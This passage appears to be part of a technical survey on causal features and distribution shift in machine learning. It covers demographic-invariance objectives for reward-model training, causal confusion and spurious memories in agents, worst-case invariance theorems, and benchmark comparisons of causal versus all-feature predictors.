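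They also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of responses, even a score that uses the true reward, can separate a successful correction from a harmful one, because the outcome depends on which responses the starting policy tends to produce. They recommend training or selecting responses with the corrected reward model, then measuring the accuracy, length, confidence and sycophancy of the resulting responses. None of the 30 published works on corrections that they surveyed reported enough to establish success by this standard.

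### Reinforcement learning on paired prompts

Demographic cues usually enter through the prompt, so these tests check whether the policy answers two versions of a prompt alike. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, built 2,582 pairs of prompts that differ only in race (Black or white) or gender (female or male). They labelled 1,737 pairs "invariant", meaning that the attribute should not affect the answer.

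The first test of the reward model scored identical responses under both prompts of a pair. The average reward was 0.24 higher under the white or male prompt. Responses written for white users gained 0.33 under the white prompt, while those written for Black users gained only 0.15. These gains combine a constant advantage of 0.24 for the white prompt with a bonus of 0.09 when the race in the prompt matches that of the user the response was written for. For gender, the matching bonus was 0.15.

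Only the bonus affects training with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method they used. GRPO samples a group of responses to one prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. A constant added to each response's score cancels out, but the bonus rewards the policy for tailoring its answers to the user's race or gender.

Demir and colleagues first fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 10,000 prompts without demographic information, so that the policy would start with little demographic bias. They then ran 1,000 steps of GRPO on the invariant pairs. Ordinary GRPO made responses more helpful but widened the gaps. It ended with larger racial and gender differences in yes-or-no decisions than any of the four remedies, and with lower accuracy on questions that call for equal treatment.

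The remedies differ in what they compare.

| Objective | What it does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Response Matching | Penalises differences in next-word probabilities between the two prompts | Penalises harmless differences, such as pronouns |
| Reward Symmetrization | Averages a response's reward under both prompts | Rewards of 10 and 2 beat rewards of 5 and 5 |
| Reward Expectation Matching | Penalises a difference in average reward between the two prompts | Rewards under different prompts have no common scale |
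| Transformed Reward Expectation Matching | Compares the average rewards of both sets of responses under the same prompt | Different advice can earn the same average reward |

Rewards for different prompts lack a common scale because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the differences between rewards for responses to the same prompt. Adding 100 to every reward under one prompt would not change any predicted preference. Suppose a policy gives equally good answers to the male and female prompts, but the reward model scores every answer 0.24 higher under the male one. Reward Expectation Matching would treat this difference as a gap and push the policy toward lower-scoring answers for men and higher-scoring answers for women.

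The transformed version avoids this. Let x and x′ be the two prompts, y and y′ responses to them, and τ a rule that swaps demographic words, such as "she" and "he". The penalty is

```
½ ( E[r(x, y)]  − E[r(x, τ(y′))] )²
  + ½ ( E[r(x′, y′)] − E[r(x′, τ(y))] )²
```

Each bracket compares two sets of responses under a single prompt, so the 0.24 cancels. A difference remains if the responses written for one group score better under that group's prompt than those written for the other. The matching bonus encourages this kind of tailoring. A model could also reduce the penalty by making its better answers worse, so training keeps the ordinary reward alongside the penalty. All the remedies reached a similar reward on prompts without demographic information.

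Three language models then scored the policies' open-ended answers on consistent substance, consistent tone, equal assumptions about the user's abilities, and lack of unwanted comments about race or gender. Ordinary GRPO scored lowest on all four, and the transformed version scored highest overall. But every remedy only slowed the growth of bias. With Reward Expectation Matching, for example, the gap in yes-or-no decisions still ended far above its starting level.

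The starting policy sets an unusually strict standard because it was even-handed and unhelpful. The experiment used one small model and one family of reward models. The researchers chose the strength of the transformed penalty partly by the judges' scores, which gives that penalty some advantage in that comparison. The judges gave identical scores to 81% of the starting policy's answers on invariant pairs, but most of those scores were near the maximum, and agreement beyond chance was only fair.

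### Why forced-choice tests disagree with free text

Response Matching did well on tests with fixed answers but much worse on open-ended ones. In one pair of prompts, users asked about the role of a male or female "change management executive". The answer about the man was mostly a general job description. The answer about the woman made her responsible for gender inclusion and praised women's empathy. Yet the policy's next-word probabilities under the two prompts were very similar on average.

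Small differences accumulate over a long answer. Suppose that, at each word, one prompt makes a demographic remark 0.5 percentage points more likely. This hardly affects a one-word answer, but over 400 words it gives an 87% chance of at least one such remark. The policy then builds on that remark. Response Matching compares the two prompts given the same text so far, so it doesn't count the remark's later consequences as a difference.

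Fixed-answer tests also gave conflicting results. On BBQ, a multiple-choice test of stereotypes, every trained policy was less biased than the starting policy on ambiguous questions. But the policy trained with ordinary GRPO got worse in yes-or-no decisions and on all four open-ended measures. The yes-or-no test averages differences over 70 scenarios, so it can miss cases in which a policy favours men in some scenarios and women in others.

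### What should stay the same, and when

For a classifier, counterfactual invariance means that the output is the same for both versions of the input. Free text needs a looser definition because two good answers can use different words, and a policy that samples its responses may answer the same prompt in different ways. Demir and colleagues therefore ask for approximately the same distribution of conclusions, recommendations, assumptions, supporting information and tone. No formula extracts these from a text, so they use reward as a substitute in training.

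Their counterfactual changes words in a prompt and keeps the rest of the request fixed. This is clearer but narrower than asking what a person's life would have been like with a different race, a question that causes difficulty in work on counterfactual fairness. A policy could pass this test while still responding to a name or dialect that suggests the same attribute, and the word-swapping rule τ does not change names.

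Invariance is not always right, so Demir and colleagues sorted their pairs into three classes.

| Class | Example | Desired behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant (1,737 pairs) | Cooking instructions for a Black or white user | The same advice and tone |
| Dependent (379 pairs) | Notable female or male filmmakers | An answer that uses the attribute |
| Agnostic (466 pairs) | Advice before a blind date | Either approach is acceptable |

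A pair also counts as dependent if the attribute changes a medical risk or if a relevant resource differs between groups. The researchers acknowledge that some of these labels are debatable.

In a further experiment, they trained on all but the agnostic pairs and applied the remedies only to the invariant ones. Judged quality on dependent pairs stayed near its starting level but fell under ordinary GRPO. However, the policy trained with the transformed objective answered fewer questions correctly when the right answer required treating groups differently. The gap in yes-or-no decisions also grew as much as under ordinary GRPO. Restricting the remedies to invariant pairs therefore doesn't guarantee that a policy will learn when to treat groups differently.

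Agreement with the user raises the same issue. A response should change when the user provides relevant evidence, and its tone may reasonably change when the user expresses an opinion, but its factual claims should not change to match a user's mistaken belief.

### When a policy learns the wrong cue

Policies can learn shortcuts without a faulty reward model. In 2019, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine described causal confusion in imitation learning, where a policy learns to copy an expert's actions. In one of their examples, a car's dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. A policy trained to copy the driver may learn to brake when the light is on, although the light is an effect of braking.

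Suppose the light shows whether the driver was braking in the previous video frame, and the driver brakes for 20 consecutive frames in every 200. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong only in the first frame of each stop and the first frame after it, so it matches the driver 99% of the time. But when a policy using this rule drives the car, it never starts to brake, so the light never comes on. High accuracy on recorded data is especially misleading here because the policy's actions change its later inputs.

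A related failure occurs when a policy learns a goal that merely coincided with the intended one during training. Di Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on video-game levels with a coin at the far end. The agent learned to run to the end, and often ignored the coin when it was elsewhere. This problem needs a different remedy from spurious associations in reward models, although Yang and colleagues treat the two as the same. The reward for collecting the coin was already correct, so changing it would not have helped. Training on levels with the coin in different places would have helped by breaking the association between the coin and the end of the level.

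Recent language-model agents can carry such associations from one task to the next in stored memories. *The Trap of Trajectory*, a 2026 paper on agents' memory, gives the example of an agent doing simulated household chores. When the task is to heat something, the agent retrieves memories that mention a microwave, and the right action is to go to the microwave. The task causes both, but the agent may learn to go to the microwave whenever a memory mentions one.

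The researchers tested four memory systems with three language models on tasks chosen to contain such patterns. The table gives results for Qwen3.6-27B on household tasks. The last two columns show how often the model's reasoning relied on a spurious pattern.

| Memory system | Accuracy on original tasks | Recorded common cause | Unrecorded common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.9% | 10.6% | 7.3% |
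| A-Mem | 76.3% | 39.5% | 61.8% |
| Mem0 | 63.7% | 44.8% | 68.3% |
| G-Memory | 68.9% | 48.3% | 73.7% |
| AriGraph | 86.2% | 52.7% | 77.4% |

Some of the increase is unavoidable, since an agent without memory cannot be misled by a memory. But the system that did best on the original tasks was also the most easily misled, probably because all four systems retrieve memories by association, which finds both useful and spurious ones. An agent also stores the results of its own actions, so acting on a false pattern once can create what looks like more evidence for it.

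## Whether causal features predict better when the data change

On real data, predictors that use every available feature have usually done better in new environments than predictors restricted to the target's causal parents. Many researchers have inferred that the causal predictors should do better, because the relation between a target and its causal parents is often stable. Fokoué makes the stronger claim that any predictor using a feature with an unstable relation to the target will do worse, in some environment, than a predictor built on causal features. A theorem supports a version of this claim.

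### The worst-case theorem

Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, start from a set of features S for which P(Y | X_S) is the same in every environment, including future ones. If nobody intervenes on the target, its causal parents form such a set. Let f_S be the predictor that outputs the average of Y given X_S. They prove that, for every other predictor f,

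```
max over P of E_P[(Y − f_S(X))²]  ≤  max over P of E_P[(Y − f(X))²]
```

Both maxima run over all distributions P that have the same P(Y | X_S), apart from a technical condition.

In any environment, replacing every feature outside S with random noise leaves P(Y | X_S) unchanged, so the theorem also covers the new environment. The other features now carry no information, so no predictor can beat f_S there. f_S has the same error as before because it ignores those features. Every other predictor therefore has at least that much error in some environment the theorem covers.

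In the lung model with all noise variances equal to 1, predicting from exposure X1 alone gives a squared error of 1, and averaging X1 with the test reading X2 lowers it to 0.5. But if a fault replaces the test readings with random numbers of the same variance, the error of the average rises to 2, while the error from exposure alone stays at 1.

The theorem requires the relation to hold in the new environment, which no test on the training data can establish. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues believe that no useful guarantee is possible without such an assumption.

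### How much rests on "arbitrary"

The theorem applies to any invariant set, not just the causal parents. If the test instrument never changes, the theorem implies that the better predictor is the one that uses both exposure and the test reading.

*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest invariant set of features when there are no hidden common causes. This set leaves out only the direct effects of the target whose mechanisms change, and everything downstream of them. In the paper's example, doctors predict skin cancer in two populations with different skin tones. Skin tone changes how one symptom appears, but another may look the same in both populations. A predictor restricted to the causes of cancer would leave out the second symptom.

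*Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (2021) gives examples where a predictor that uses all the stable features has a higher worst-case error than one that uses only some of them.

When there are hidden common causes, whether causal features predict better depends on the kind of intervention. In the version of the lung model where poverty is a hidden common cause, the causal slope of severity on exposure is 1, but least squares gives 1.5.

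| Change to exposure | Error with slope 1.5 | Error with slope 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 2 |
| Rises by 1 for everyone | 1.75 | 2 |
| Rises by 3 for everyone | 3.75 | 2 |
| Assigned at random, with variance 2 | 2.5 | 2 |

The larger slope predicts better until exposure rises by about 1.4. Randomly assigning exposure breaks its link with poverty, and then no slope predicts better than the causal one. Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2020) prove in *A causal framework for distribution generalization* that the causal function is optimal in the worst case if the interventions considered include at least one of this kind. For linear models, they prove the same if the interventions can make the inputs vary without limit in every direction.

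As with anchor regression, another predictor may have a lower worst-case error than the causal function if the interventions are milder, but choosing it requires knowing how mild they are. Christiansen and colleagues also showed that a predictor designed for a larger set of interventions than actually occurs still has a worst-case error no higher than the causal function's, while one designed for too small a set can do worse than the causal function. It is therefore safer to overestimate the changes.

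### How much rests on "worst case"

A predictor can have the best worst case and still do worse in almost every environment that anyone meets. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues therefore also compared average errors. In their model, the environments differ in a coefficient γ that sets how the target affects another feature:

```
X2 := γY + N2
```

If γ averages zero across environments, pooling the training data and using all the features is provably never better, on average, than using the invariant set. If γ has some other average, the invariant set does better once γ varies enough.

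The lung model shows how much variation that takes. A predictor trained where γ = 1 is the average of X1 and X2. If γ has mean 1 and variance v in later environments, this predictor's expected error is 0.5 + 0.5v, against 1 for the causal predictor, which uses exposure alone. The causal predictor therefore has the lower expected error only if v exceeds 1. If γ is normally distributed with v = 1, the sign of the test reading is reversed in about one environment in six. Variation that large is possible, but few people who collect data from several hospitals would expect it.

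The average advantage of causal features also depends on having few training environments. With very many training environments drawn from the same source as the later ones, pooled least squares would find the linear predictor with the lowest average error, so no linear predictor that uses only causes could do better on average.

### The comparisons of 2020 and 2024

In 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz introduced DomainBed, the collection of image tests on which Behnam and Wang later tried SaCRL. Earlier researchers had tuned their methods in different ways, so Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz gave every method the same random search over settings. None of the methods designed to generalise to new environments, including IRM and VREx, systematically beat ERM. *A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization* (2024) reports the same pattern on WILDS, another collection of difficult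 generalisation tasks, although the paper's own causally motivated method beat ERM on almost every dataset.

DomainBed tested training methods, and IRM's theoretical failures could explain a poor result even if causal features are best. A more direct test is to give standard methods the causal features and measure how well they predict in new domains. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) did this for 16 classification tasks on tabular data from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics.

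The researchers used existing research and expert advice to sort the features of each task into overlapping groups. For diabetes, the four "causal" features included education and former smoking. A wider group of 17 "arguably causal" features added others, such as obesity and diet, that may affect diabetes but may also be affected by it. Six features, including high blood pressure and heart disease, were anti-causal. The researchers trained models on some domains, chose settings by accuracy in those domains, and tested the models on others. For diabetes, the domains were groups of people of different races. The main results came from about 42,000 trained models.

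- Predictors with all the features had the highest accuracy in both the old and the new domains on all 16 tasks, up to error bars.
- Accuracy fell significantly less for all the features than for the causal ones on seven tasks. The causal features had the smaller fall only for hospital mortality, where they just predicted the more common outcome.
- On the five tasks with anti-causal features, adding these to the causal features improved accuracy in the new domain every time.
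- On the eight tasks with enough training domains to run them, IRM, VREx and similar methods never improved on standard models that used the arguably causal features.

Invariant causal prediction returned any causes at all on only one of the six tasks where the researchers tried it.

Errors in sorting features into causal and non-causal don't seem to explain the main result. Nastl and Hardt checked for them by removing features from the causal set one at a time, adding features to the arguably causal set, and trying 500 random subsets per task. The exceptions came from one task, predicting whether a pupil answers a question correctly. In that task, accuracy in new schools improved when the model left out the skill being tested, although that skill is surely a cause of the answer.

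### Which features made the difference

Nastl and Hardt chose their causal features conservatively, which risked leaving out real causes. The worst-case theorem requires all of the target's causal parents, so their results do not contradict it. They say so themselves, and instead question how realistic the theorem's assumptions are.

*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) used the same groups of features on several of these tasks. The table gives average accuracy in new domains. XGBoost, the first method, combines many decision trees.

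| Method | Causal features | Arguably causal features | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Neural network, ERM | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| IRM | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| VREx | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

The researchers drew each method's settings at random for these figures instead of tuning them, which may have hurt IRM and VREx most. Comparing feature sets is more informative than comparing methods. XGBoost's accuracy rose 6.8 points when it moved from the causal to the arguably causal features, and only another 0.3 when it used all the features. For three of the five methods, adding the remaining features slightly lowered accuracy. The results are therefore strong evidence against restricting a model to a short list of undisputed causes, but only weak evidence against restricting it to a generous list of plausible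 ones.

In another reply, *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) re-examined three of the tasks where using all the features had the largest advantage. Many of the features that Nastl and Hardt had labelled causal, such as race in the income task, were among those whose relation to the target changed most between domains, while for many of the features labelled non-causal it hardly changed. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either the causal labels were wrong or there were unmeasured confounders.

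A third possible explanation is that the theory guarantees a stable relation only between the target and all its parents together, so a single cause's relation to the target can change when the other causes change. Whatever the explanation, causal features were no more stable than other features on these tasks, so it is not surprising that they generalised no better.

Machlanski and colleagues also simulated a case in which the causal feature should win:

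```
y = a·x + s × (b·r) + noise
```

Here x is the causal feature, r stands for the other features, and s is 1 in training and −1 in the test. With a single feature r, a and b equal to 1, and all variances equal to 1, a predictor using both features has an error of 1 in training and 5 in the test, while one using only x has an error of 2 in both. Read as an SCM, though, the equation would make r a cause of y whose effect reverses between training and test. The simulation therefore shows that dropping unstable features can help, but those features need not be non-causal.

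Dropping them can help outside such simple formulas too. *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?* (2023) gives an example where a causally constrained model had a higher error than an unconstrained one under the training conditions but a lower error after the correlations between the features changed.

### Stand-ins for missing causes

As Zuo and Wang showed, a feature that isn't a cause can stand in for a cause that the dataset lacks. In their model, the target has a recorded cause C2 and an unrecorded cause C1:

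```
Y := C1 + C2 + NY
X := C1 − C2 + NX
```

X has no effect on Y, but X + C2 equals C1 plus noise, so X helps estimate the missing cause, C1. With all variances equal to 1, the best predictor is 1.5 × C2 + 0.5 × X. The table compares this predictor with the one that uses only the recorded cause, C2.

| Change to the model | Error using C2 | Error using C2 and X |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1.5 |
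| C1 rises by 2 on average | 6 | 2.5 |
| C2 varies more | 2 | 1.5 |
| X gains extra noise of variance 8 | 2 | 3.5 |

In the second row, the change affects a real cause, yet the predictor restricted to causes loses the most accuracy because it cannot detect that C1 has risen. Leaving X out improves prediction only when X itself becomes noisier, and the noise in X has to triple before that happens.

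Reddy and colleagues argue that hidden confounding of this general kind explains why ERM and large sets of features do so well. They show that when a hidden confounder changes between environments, a good predictor has to learn relations specific to each environment. In simulations, adding features that the confounder affects reduced error.

Their evidence that real datasets have this problem is less convincing. They found that the distribution of the inputs, the distribution of the target and the relation between the two all changed between domains. Hidden confounding would produce this pattern, but so would separate changes to the inputs and to the target's own equation. Most of their estimates of how much the relation changed are close to 2, but the true value cannot exceed 1 bit for a yes-or-no target, so the estimates must be badly biased.

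The same problem arises when the causes are selected automatically. *Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025) presents a model that uses only the direct causes of patients' outcomes. The paper cites the worst-case theorem to support this choice, but a version of the model that used all the variables did even better in the tests of generalisation.

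### Benchmarks without the relevant shift

A predictor can score better on a benchmark by using a spurious feature if that feature stays reliable in the test environment. In the original lung model, for example, raising the variance of the noise in the test reading from 1 to 1.5 changes a mechanism, but the predictor built on that reading would still beat the one built on exposure, as it does in the training data.

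On many benchmarks, the models that are more accurate in training are also more accurate in the new environment, a pattern known as accuracy on the line. Salaudeen and colleagues argued in 2025 that such benchmarks favour ERM because their shifts don't disrupt the spurious correlations it uses. To test robustness, a benchmark would need a shift large enough that relying on the spurious feature reduces accuracy.

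Bell and colleagues found in 2024 that the best method often differs between benchmarks built around spurious correlations. They suggest choosing a method by its results on the benchmark most like the problem at hand.

These criticisms are fair, but proponents could also use them to dismiss every unfavourable result, and then no evidence could count against causal methods. Nastl and Hardt say the burden of proof is now on proponents to provide real datasets where causal methods succeed. The two promising candidates they name are predicting deaths from pneumonia outside hospitals and predicting hospital deaths after changes to the clinical information system. A convincing test would specify the expected change in advance and show that it occurred, before anyone compared the predictors.

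If most data changes in practice show accuracy on the line, ERM on all the features is a sensible default, even though the benchmarks provide little evidence about rarer and more harmful changes.

### Using unstable features when they can be trusted

A predictor can use an unstable feature in some environments and not in others, based on a check of how the feature behaves in each new environment. Sometimes this check needs no labels.

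In 2023, Eastwood and colleagues proposed a way to use unstable features in a new environment where the labels are unknown. A predictor built on stable features guesses the labels, and the method learns from these guesses how the unstable features relate to the label there. The method requires the stable and unstable features to be independent given the label.

Colored MNIST illustrates the idea. Digit shape predicts the label correctly 75% of the time in every environment. Suppose that in a new environment, shape gives a label of 1 for only 30% of the red images. If p is the true share of red images with label 1, then

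```
0.30 = 0.75p + 0.25(1 − p),   so p = 0.1
```

Now 90% of red images have the label 0. If 90% of green images have the label 1, a predictor that reverses its use of colour will be right 90% of the time, compared with 75% for shape alone. Colour is then the most useful feature available, even though it is unstable, and reversing its use required no new labels. The correction relies on knowing how accurate the stable predictor is, and it becomes unreliable as that accuracy approaches 50%. Reddy and colleagues note that ERM remained competitive with Eastwood's method on a medical dataset not constructed for this problem.

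Zuo and Wang's method, environment-adaptive covariate selection, only chooses which features to use. It has four steps.

1. Fit a predictor for each candidate subset of the features, using the pooled training data.
2. Summarise the inputs in each training environment, for example by their averages, standard deviations and correlations.
3. Train a selector that takes the summary and picks the subsets with the lowest error in those environments.
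4. In a new environment, compute the summary from unlabelled inputs and use the subset, or weighted mixture of subsets, that the selector picks.

In the model with the missing cause, extra noise in X increases its variance and weakens its correlation with C2. The selector can therefore learn to drop X when this happens.

Zuo and Wang tested the method on hourly bike rentals in Washington, D.C., with four weather measurements as features and each of 730 days as an environment. They also predicted the logarithm of income from US census data, with the 50 states and Puerto Rico as environments. The contextual predictor in the table uses the same kind of summary to adjust every coefficient, not just the choice of features.

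| Method | Squared error, bike rentals | Squared error, log income |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares, all features | 35.08 | 0.6165 |
| Anchor regression | 35.10 | 0.6153 |
| Invariant causal prediction | 47.44 | Too slow to run |
| Adaptive selection | 33.78 | 0.6140 |
| Contextual predictor | 30.37 | 0.6134 |

Adaptive selection reduced the error by about 4% on the bike data. On the income data, the differences were small compared with the variation between groups of states. Invariant causal prediction did badly on the bike data because it found no causes in any run and so predicted the same value for every hour.

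The contextual predictor did best on both datasets, but its flexibility is risky in an unfamiliar environment. When Zuo and Wang gave it a fixed summary of the census data instead of a learned one, its squared error for Alaska was 24.11, compared with 0.89 for adaptive selection and 0.78 for ordinary least squares.

No method that uses only unlabelled inputs can always choose correctly between keeping and dropping a feature. In the model with the missing cause, adding noise of variance 8 to C1 has exactly the same effect on the distribution of C2 and X as adding it to X. Dropping X raises the error from 3.5 to 10 if the noise was added to C1, but lowers it from 3.5 to 2 if the noise was added to X. Telling the two cases apart requires labels or knowledge of where the noise was added.

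### What a few labels can add

Kostin and colleagues assume that the analyst has plenty of data from the old environments and a few labelled cases from the new one. Even incomplete causal knowledge can be used to list feature sets that might be invariant. The analyst trains a predictor on each set using the old data, then uses the new labels to choose among the predictors.

The procedure fits an ordinary regression to half of the new labels and discards any candidate whose predictions are too far from the regression's. If no candidate remains, it returns the regression. Otherwise, it uses the other half of the labels to combine the remaining candidates, discards those far from the combination, and repeats the combining and discarding until the set of candidates stops changing. The initial comparison with the regression guards against old data that would make the predictions worse.

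Choosing among k candidates with n new labels adds an error of roughly log(k)/n, while a regression on the new data alone, with d features, has an excess error of roughly d/n. For 16 candidates, 100 features and 200 labels, these are 0.014 and 0.5, ignoring constants that depend on the data. Choosing has this advantage only if one of the candidates predicts well and the others are clearly worse. Kostin and colleagues prove that no algorithm can reliably pick the better candidate when the candidates' errors in the new environment differ by less than about log(k)/n.

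They also show that, in linear SCMs, large changes in the mechanisms produce large differences between the candidates. Causal knowledge therefore helps most when the changes are large, which agrees with the worst-case theory. But the aim here is to predict well in one particular environment, where the best candidate may well include effects of the target.

### Does doing well everywhere require a causal model?

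In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove a result about an agent that makes a decision under many different interventions and knows which one is in force. The agent's regret is the expected reward it loses compared with the best possible decision.

If the agent has no regret under a sufficiently rich set of interventions, its decisions determine the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that affect the reward. If its regret is small, they determine these approximately. Both results hold for almost all models, provided the decision does not alter those variables and the best decision depends on the intervention.

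A simple bet shows how decisions can reveal a causal model. Suppose a patient has a disease with probability p, and an agent bets on whether the patient is ill without seeing any symptoms. An intervention gives the patient the disease with probability q and otherwise changes nothing, so the chance of illness becomes q + (1 − q)p. An agent with no regret switches its bet to "ill" when this chance passes one half. If it switches at q = 0.375, then p must be 0.2.

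An observer can repeat this after setting the patient's exposure to a high or low value. If the switching point moves, exposure affects the disease. Setting the test reading does not move the switching point, because the reading is only an effect of the disease.

The theorem assumes an agent that already does well under all these interventions. Training on one environment does not guarantee this, so the theorem does not imply that ordinary training finds a causal model. For example, the least-squares predictor in the lung model is the best possible under its training conditions but fails when the instrument jams.

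Richens and Everitt's theorem also doesn't imply that predictors should use only causes. An agent can rely on the test reading when it knows the instrument is working and ignore the reading when it knows the instrument has jammed. In the worst-case theorem, using only causes is best because the predictor must apply one fixed rule without knowing what has changed. Richens and Everitt's agent does know what has changed, and it can use a causal model to work out how to adapt its rule to each change.

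### Choosing a predictor

The choice between sets of features depends on which changes are likely, how much accuracy the worst of them would remove, and how much accuracy is lost by preparing for it. In the XGBoost results, using all the features gave an accuracy of 77.0% in new domains, and using only the causal features gave 69.9%. If a more harmful change reduced the first figure to 50% and left the second unchanged, the causal features would have the higher average accuracy only when that change affected more than 26% of cases.

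Errors may also do more harm during such a change, for example because they all affect one group of patients. If each error then does three times as much harm, the threshold falls to 11%.

Using the more generous list of causes, the arguably causal features, gives up much less accuracy. These features gave an accuracy of 76.7%, so if they too kept their accuracy during the harmful change, a risk of that change of just over 1% would justify using them. Whether they would keep it depends on which mechanisms change. It therefore makes more sense to ask whether each feature's relation to the target is likely to break than to ask only whether the feature is a cause.

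The analyst can estimate the lost accuracy from existing data by training with and without the doubtful features. The frequency and size of future changes are harder to estimate, but records of past changes in equipment, staff or policy can help. If labels from the new environment will arrive soon, the analyst has less reason to give up accuracy in advance. The case for a worst-case predictor is strongest when labels will arrive late, a failure would do serious harm, and the analyst can name the mechanism that is likely to change.
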